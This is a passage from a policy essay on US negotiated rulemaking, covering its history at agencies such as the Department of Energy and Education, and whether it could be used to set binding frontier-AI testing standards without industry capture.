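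The requirement to adopt the committee's recommendations is harder to copy. Judge Posner objected when an official promised to follow a committee's consensus, and Congress gave this committee's advice much more weight than such a promise would. That gave the members good reason to do the work well, but it would also have made a self-serving committee much more dangerous.

Thaw believes the case is unique and may have come about by congressional accident, which makes it hard to generalise from. It is also hard to show that a company acted against its own interests, because a costly security requirement can suit a large organisation that already meets it or wants its smaller competitors to pay for it too. Security may also be an unusually favourable subject, since an organisation that holds patients' records has its own reasons to fear a breach.

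### Appliance efficiency

The Department of Energy has used reg-neg itself for technical standards. It sets minimum efficiency levels for appliances and commercial equipment, and the test procedures that determine whether a product meets them. In 2012 it considered negotiating changes to its certification programme for commercial heating, cooling and refrigeration equipment. Schuck and Kochevar quote the department's convening report, which favoured negotiation because the technical issues were complex and the talks might repair a strained relationship with the industry.

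In a notice about its appliance programme, the Department of Energy predicted that negotiated proposals would attract fewer comments and need fewer changes before becoming final. Staff at the Northwest Power and Conservation Council (2018), a regional energy planning body that took part in the programme, called the department's appliance advisory committee a "very effective" way to reach balanced and achievable standards and recommended that it continue.

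The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center took the opposite view, arguing that the negotiations represented consumers inadequately and gave businesses an opportunity to restrict competition. The department's notice had listed consumers among the groups with representatives in its negotiations, so the dispute is partly about whether having a seat is enough to represent consumers adequately. Whether a consumer benefits from paying more for a refrigerator and less for electricity depends on the amounts, and manufacturers and environmental groups have no particular reason to get that balance right.

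The centre mainly objected to the "direct final rule". The energy statute lets the department issue a final standard at the same time as the proposal when manufacturers, states, efficiency advocates and other relevant interests jointly recommend it. The public can still comment afterwards, and the department can withdraw the rule if the objections are serious enough. But the procedure weakens Schuck and Kochevar's reply to Funk, which relied on public comment to catch a bad bargain before it became final. The centre wanted Congress to restrict direct final rules or, failing that, to require consumer representatives in the negotiations that lead to them.

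These assessments are predictions and opinions, and none compares the energy savings or prices under negotiated standards with those under ordinary ones. The Department of Energy's experience does offer a practical lesson, which is that test procedures should be settled before standards are negotiated, because an agreed limit means little if the negotiators don't know how it will be measured. In a proposal to revise its procedures for appliance rules, the department offered to publish final test procedures at least 180 days before proposing the standards that depend on them.

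### How often agencies negotiate now

Most agencies have stopped choosing reg-neg. Jeffrey Lubbers, an administrative law scholar, counted 63 new committees from 1991 to 1999 and 22 from 2000 to 2007. Schuck and Kochevar extended his search and found 13 announcements of new committees between December 2007 and April 2013.

| Period | Committees or announcements | Required by statute | Voluntary |
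|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1999 | 63 | 23 | 40 |
| 2000–2007 | 22 | 15 | 7 |
| December 2007–April 2013 | 13 | 11 | 2 |

Schuck and Kochevar described a gentle decline in total use after 2007, but they counted announcements, whereas Lubbers had counted committees. Two of their 13 announcements together produced seven committees, so the committee total is about 18, or just over three a year. That is no lower than the rate Lubbers found for 2000 to 2007. Voluntary use, however, collapsed from more than four committees a year in the 1990s to fewer than one every two years. The Congressional Research Service found in 2021 that few agencies still seemed to negotiate unless a statute required it.

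Agencies turned away from reg-neg partly because of cost. They have to pay for a convener, a facilitator and technical analysis at the start, while any savings come later, if at all. Reg-neg also lost its main sponsor when Congress stopped funding ACUS in 1995. By the time ACUS reopened in 2010, agencies had moved to less formal methods. An EPA official said in 2001 that the agency was emphasizing public meetings and workshops. ACUS's *Negotiated Rulemaking and Other Options for Public Engagement* (2017) presents reg-neg alongside other ways of involving the public.

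The White House has its own reasons to be wary of negotiated rulemaking. Its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews important rules before agencies publish them and can ask for changes that reflect the president's priorities. Those changes are harder to make once a committee has agreed on the text and expects the agency to keep to it. Negotiation therefore limits the president's freedom as well as the agency's.

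The Department of Education is the most prominent agency that has to negotiate its rules. The Higher Education Act requires it to use reg-neg for rules on federal student aid, and to seek advice beforehand from students, colleges, lenders and others. The secretary can waive the negotiation only by finding it impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, and must publish the reasons. The department held its 2025 and 2026 negotiations because of this legal duty, so they don't show that agencies are returning to reg-neg by choice.

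Compulsory negotiation can also be applied to subjects that don't suit it. Schuck and Kochevar criticise its use for school standards and testing under the No Child Left Behind Act, where the negotiators included parents and representatives of "business interests". These groups' broad concerns overlapped but were not directly opposed, so they had few useful trades to make. The Department of Education later negotiated a replacement for its 2016 rule on "borrower defense", which covers loan relief for students whose colleges misled them. The committee did not reach consensus, and the department issued its own rule in 2019. The Department of Agriculture had a narrower task when Congress ordered it to negotiate a rule on reporting wholesale pork prices. That committee, which included pig producers, meatpackers and retailers, reached agreement, and the department based its 2012 rule on the agreed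 text.

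## Could AI standards be negotiated without capture?

Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal to write AI standards under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act. The closest precedent is Rubinstein's proposal, in *Privacy and Regulatory Innovation* (2011), that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) negotiate a rule on advertising targeted by tracking people online. Advertisers wanted to let people opt out of tracking, while privacy groups wanted companies to ask permission first. Rubinstein admitted that negotiation might look quixotic, but he thought both sides had reasons to fear failure. The industry faced a new law or tougher enforcement, and the advocates faced a Congress worried about the advertising revenue that pays for free websites. The industry also understood the technology much better than the FTC or the advocates did, and negotiating would give it a reason to share what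 it knew.

His plan depended on Congress passing a privacy law that gave the FTC power to make the rule. In 2012 the White House proposed codes of conduct written by companies, civil society and experts instead of rulemaking. Brookings' *Rulemaking and its discontents* recounts that the proposal's drafters considered rulemaking too cumbersome for a fast-changing technology. Anyone proposing to negotiate AI standards through rulemaking will also need an agency with the legal power to issue them, and will face the same objection that the process is too cumbersome.

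### The nearest proposals for AI

*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that everyone affected by AI should share in governing it. Under co-governance, members of the public hold part of the decision-making power, help set the agenda and meet regularly over months or years. This proposal is more ambitious than reg-neg but much less specific about who would write a technical requirement.

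The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods but does not regulate, has a more modest project. NIST collects views on a topic, writes a preliminary text called a "zero draft", and passes it to private standards bodies to finish under their own procedures. This involves more people at the start, but the resulting standard is voluntary.

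Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies modelled it on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Unlike FINRA, which answers to the federal Securities and Exchange Commission, the AI body would have no government overseer.

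The three companies had first wanted a public-private regulator. Li Jia (2026), summarising reporting by The Information for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, wrote that the White House had drafted an order creating one. The draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. In a reg-neg, the other affected interests would have taken part in negotiating that first agreement.

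### The voluntary talks of 2026

The US government has been negotiating with AI companies directly. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which developers would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. In July, The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026) described talks over benchmarks, release timelines and who could use the models at home and abroad. The process for measuring models' hacking abilities was to be classified, and companies would face no penalty for declining to take part.

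The public has learned little about the result. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) called the framework secretive in August. In November, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information) reported that the administration was still withholding information about it. The framework also may not be very voluntary. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the AI policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

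A second set of commitments is more public but requires less. On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the president. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026) reported that under the accord, companies put their own safety controls in place and submit them to internal and external review. The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the White House published a list, described in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form a safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls.

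These standards will be internal to six companies, so the January deadline will not produce a common test that a regulator could enforce. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

A reg-neg committee would have to work in public, from choosing its members to taking comments on its text. Some secrecy would still be reasonable, because publishing a detailed test for whether a model can help build a biological weapon is dangerous. The law on advisory committees allows for some secrecy. There seems to be less reason to keep the public from knowing who is negotiating, which models the framework covers, or what happens when a model fails.

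### A worked example: testing for dangerous capabilities

Suppose an agency wanted a binding rule on how frontier developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into a power company's network. The rule would have to specify which models it covers, when testing happens, how hard testers must try to draw out hidden abilities, who sees the results, and which results require the developer to stop.

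ARI's blueprint answers some of these questions. It would cover companies that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It names five areas of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of human control

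It also covers models that a company uses only internally, since a model can become dangerous before anyone outside has access to it.

The first criterion in section 563 is the need for a rule, which is fairly easy to argue. Three states have laws requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, but ARI points out that these laws do not guarantee that a framework is adequate. Finding an agency with the power to act is harder, because the Negotiated Rulemaking Act gives agencies a procedure but no new powers.

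NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests models, but it cannot issue binding rules for developers. The FTC can make rules against unfair or deceptive practices. Rubinstein described how Congress made this rulemaking harder in 1980 by requiring, among other things, hearings with limited cross-examination and a statement on how prevalent the practice is. The prevalence statement is an awkward requirement for a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

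So Congress would probably have to act first. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* describes a bill that would have the FTC set disclosure requirements for the largest models, which is a start but falls short of a testing rule. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a bipartisan House draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI. In a legislative framework quoted in ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026), the White House tells Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It favours working through existing regulators, so a bill that gives the power to the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent, might be the easiest to pass. The rest of the example assumes that Congress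 has passed one.

**Seats.** The Act asks for a limited number of identifiable interests. Only a handful of companies would have to obey the rule, which helps, but many more organisations would want a say. When NIST formed a consortium on AI measurement, more than 280 organisations joined. With 25 seats, that is about 11 organisations per seat. They would have to form caucuses, and a committee might look something like this:

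| Interest | Seats |
|---|---|
| Frontier developers that keep their models closed | 3 |
| Developers of models that anyone can download | 2 |
| Businesses that build products on the models | 2 |
| Chip and cloud companies | 1 |
| Independent testers and auditors | 3 |
| Academic researchers | 3 |
| Biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists | 3 |
| Consumer, civil liberties and labour groups | 4 |
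| State governments | 2 |
| The agency | 1 |

Industry has eight of the 24 seats (the first four rows), which is the one-third ceiling that ACUS recommended for any single interest. But an agency that looked only at members' employers could underestimate industry's influence, because testers and auditors may earn most of their income from the developers. If they side with their clients, industry's share rises to 11 seats, or 46%. If the academics also depend on companies for money or access to models, it reaches 58%.

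Harter's view that a few people can argue for consumers' main concerns is plausible for test methods, since almost everyone wants a test that works. It is less plausible for how much risk a company may impose on everyone else, or how long people should wait for a useful model while testing continues, because people disagree about these questions and have not authorised any advocacy group to settle them. Congress should decide at least the broad level of protection before the talks start, as it would under ARI's plan to write the areas of risk into the statute.

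The parties have things to trade. Developers want predictable release dates, confidentiality and a single federal test in place of several state ones. Safety groups want independent access to models before release and coverage of internal use. ARI's blueprint already contains one such exchange, because complying with the federal rules would satisfy any equivalent or weaker state requirement.

Companies' willingness to negotiate also depends on what they expect without a deal. A developer that fears the government will hold up its next model without explanation should be willing to make concessions to get a written rule. A developer that expects the voluntary accord to continue, under which it writes its own standards, has much less reason to negotiate. The administration therefore strongly influences whether a committee could succeed, even before anyone chooses its members.

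At the median pace of the negotiated rules Coglianese studied, a committee announced in January 2027 would produce a final rule in the autumn of 2028. Developers release new frontier models every few months, so a list of specific benchmarks would probably be obsolete before it took effect. The definition of a covered model would also become outdated, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. For this reason, ARI wants the regulator to review the 10²⁶ threshold on a fixed cycle.

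A committee could still agree on things that change slowly, such as how long testers get with a model, whether they can test it with its safeguards removed, who receives the results, and who can order a halt. The agency would then need the power to update the tests without reconvening the committee. Otherwise each update would need a new consensus, and a company whose models pass the old test could keep it in force by refusing to agree.

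On this evidence, the example fails the section 563 criteria today because no agency has the authority. With a suitable statute, a rule on testing procedure could meet the criteria, but a rule setting detailed tests or acceptable risk levels probably could not.

### How capture could work inside the committee

Capture can happen without bribery or even bad-faith argument. Suppose a developer knows from internal work that one test will flag its next model and another will not. It can recommend the second on respectable technical grounds, such as lower cost or more consistent scores. The other members cannot see the internal results, so they cannot tell whether the recommendation is sincere or self-serving.

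Bargaining may bring out private information about costs, as Harter expected, but it is less likely to bring out information about hazards, because a company gains little by revealing that its model is more dangerous than others think. Even on EPA committees, which dealt with technologies that outsiders could buy and measure, some members complained that others withheld information.

Unequal resources make this worse. A frontier developer can assign a team to every working group, bring new experiments to each meeting and draft text overnight. A small civil liberties group will send one person who has other work to do and who, when tired, will tend to accept the developer's draft.

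Whoever chooses the members can also settle much of the outcome in advance. According to Li Jia, for example, the planned industry body would write the criteria for which models need evaluation, and some people in the industry fear that it will shut out rivals, especially developers of open models. The pool of qualified people is small. One person under discussion as a scientific adviser to the body sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. These ties are not evidence of bias, but an agency that excluded everyone with such ties would lose much of the expertise it needs.

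Finally, the veto is worth less to some members than to others. A consumer group that blocks a weak rule may end up with no rule, which is often what the strongest company wanted.

Interviews with AI policy experts suggest that much of industry's influence comes earlier still. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked 17 experts how industry might capture US policy on general-purpose AI. Fifteen named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers take up and how they frame them. Thirteen named advocacy, ten named the capture of academic research, and nine named the management of information. The experts worried that capture could lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals too heavily.

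These are the judgements of 17 people, so they show which channels experts worry about but don't measure how often capture happens. They still matter for a negotiated rule because, although public meetings would expose some of the advocacy, the agency would set the committee's agenda and academic members would keep their existing sources of funding.

### Testing the safeguards

Balanced seats are necessary, but the seat table shows how easily a committee can look balanced when most of its members depend on the industry. The agency should require applicants to disclose their funding, contracts and shareholdings, and should count members with the industry if most of their income comes from it. Splitting the industry's seats between closed and open developers would also help, because each group has a reason to object to a test that only the other's models can pass. The split would not help when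 both groups are willing to leave a burden with the public.

Paying participants is a cheap way to reduce the gap in resources. On an AI committee, smaller groups would need money for technical staff and computing time to check the companies' claims. Rubinstein asked whether government or industry should pay for advocates to take part. Government money is safer, since a group that depends on the companies for its budget has a reason not to oppose them.

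Independent testing is the most valuable safeguard because it directly addresses what developers know about their models and others don't. If government testers had examined the models before the talks began, a developer could not choose a convenient test without someone else in the room knowing. Under ARI's blueprint, the government would conduct every examination at first. Accredited private firms could join later, and in the final phase the developer would pick one examiner for each area of risk and the government would assign another. The government would still conduct some examinations itself to check the private firms' work.

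ARI admits that no healthy market for such firms exists yet. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asked who audits the AI auditors, though Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter accreditation. CAISI may also lack the capacity for the government's share of the work. According to Li Jia, some of those planning the industry body doubted that CAISI's current resources would cover the growing need for tests.

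The agency's legal freedom to depart from the negotiated text is the last safeguard against capture. But an official who has spent a year in the talks will be reluctant to reopen the deal, and one without independent test results will not know which clause to reopen. An administration that wants a weak rule can also use this freedom to weaken a strong agreement.

### Should the parties write the standard at all?

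ARI would give developers a smaller role than reg-neg does. It accepts that they have the deepest technical expertise and should have real influence on the content of standards, but adds that "input is different from authorship". The regulator would draw on company practice, government analysis and independent research, then set the minimum itself. If one developer showed that a stronger measure worked, the regulator could raise the minimum for everyone, and no review could reduce the public's protection.

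This is a serious objection to reg-neg, because the committee drafts the text. Someone who shares ARI's view could still use a committee for the procedural parts of a testing rule and leave the level of protection to the agency. The agency would still get much of the information that negotiation produces, but developers would have less reason to provide it if they could not bargain over what they care about most.

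In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark doubt that consensus is a fitting aim for AI standards that involve value judgments. When people disagree about how much risk is acceptable, a text everyone can sign may be vague or leave out the question that divided them. Hadfield and Clark propose that governments set the required outcomes and make companies buy oversight from competing, licensed private regulators. This returns the value judgments to elected governments, but a company that picks its own regulator has a reason to pick a lenient one. A government would have to be willing to revoke licences, and it would need much of the same technical knowledge to know when.

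Supporters of private standards want government to play a smaller role. A standards body can use engineers who would never join an agency, and it can revise a test without a new rulemaking. The White House framework favours industry-led standards. Even Rubinstein, who wanted negotiated rules for privacy, thought companies, academics and international standards bodies should define the measures of good performance, rather than government. Regulators could then adopt those measures once they had matured.

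The case is strong for measurement methods, which need frequent revision and which outsiders can check by running them. A private body may be captured too, but its standard binds nobody until an agency adopts it, so the agency can test it first. The case is much weaker for deciding which models need testing and what score makes a model too dangerous to release. Companies have the most money at stake in those decisions, and better measurement alone cannot settle them.
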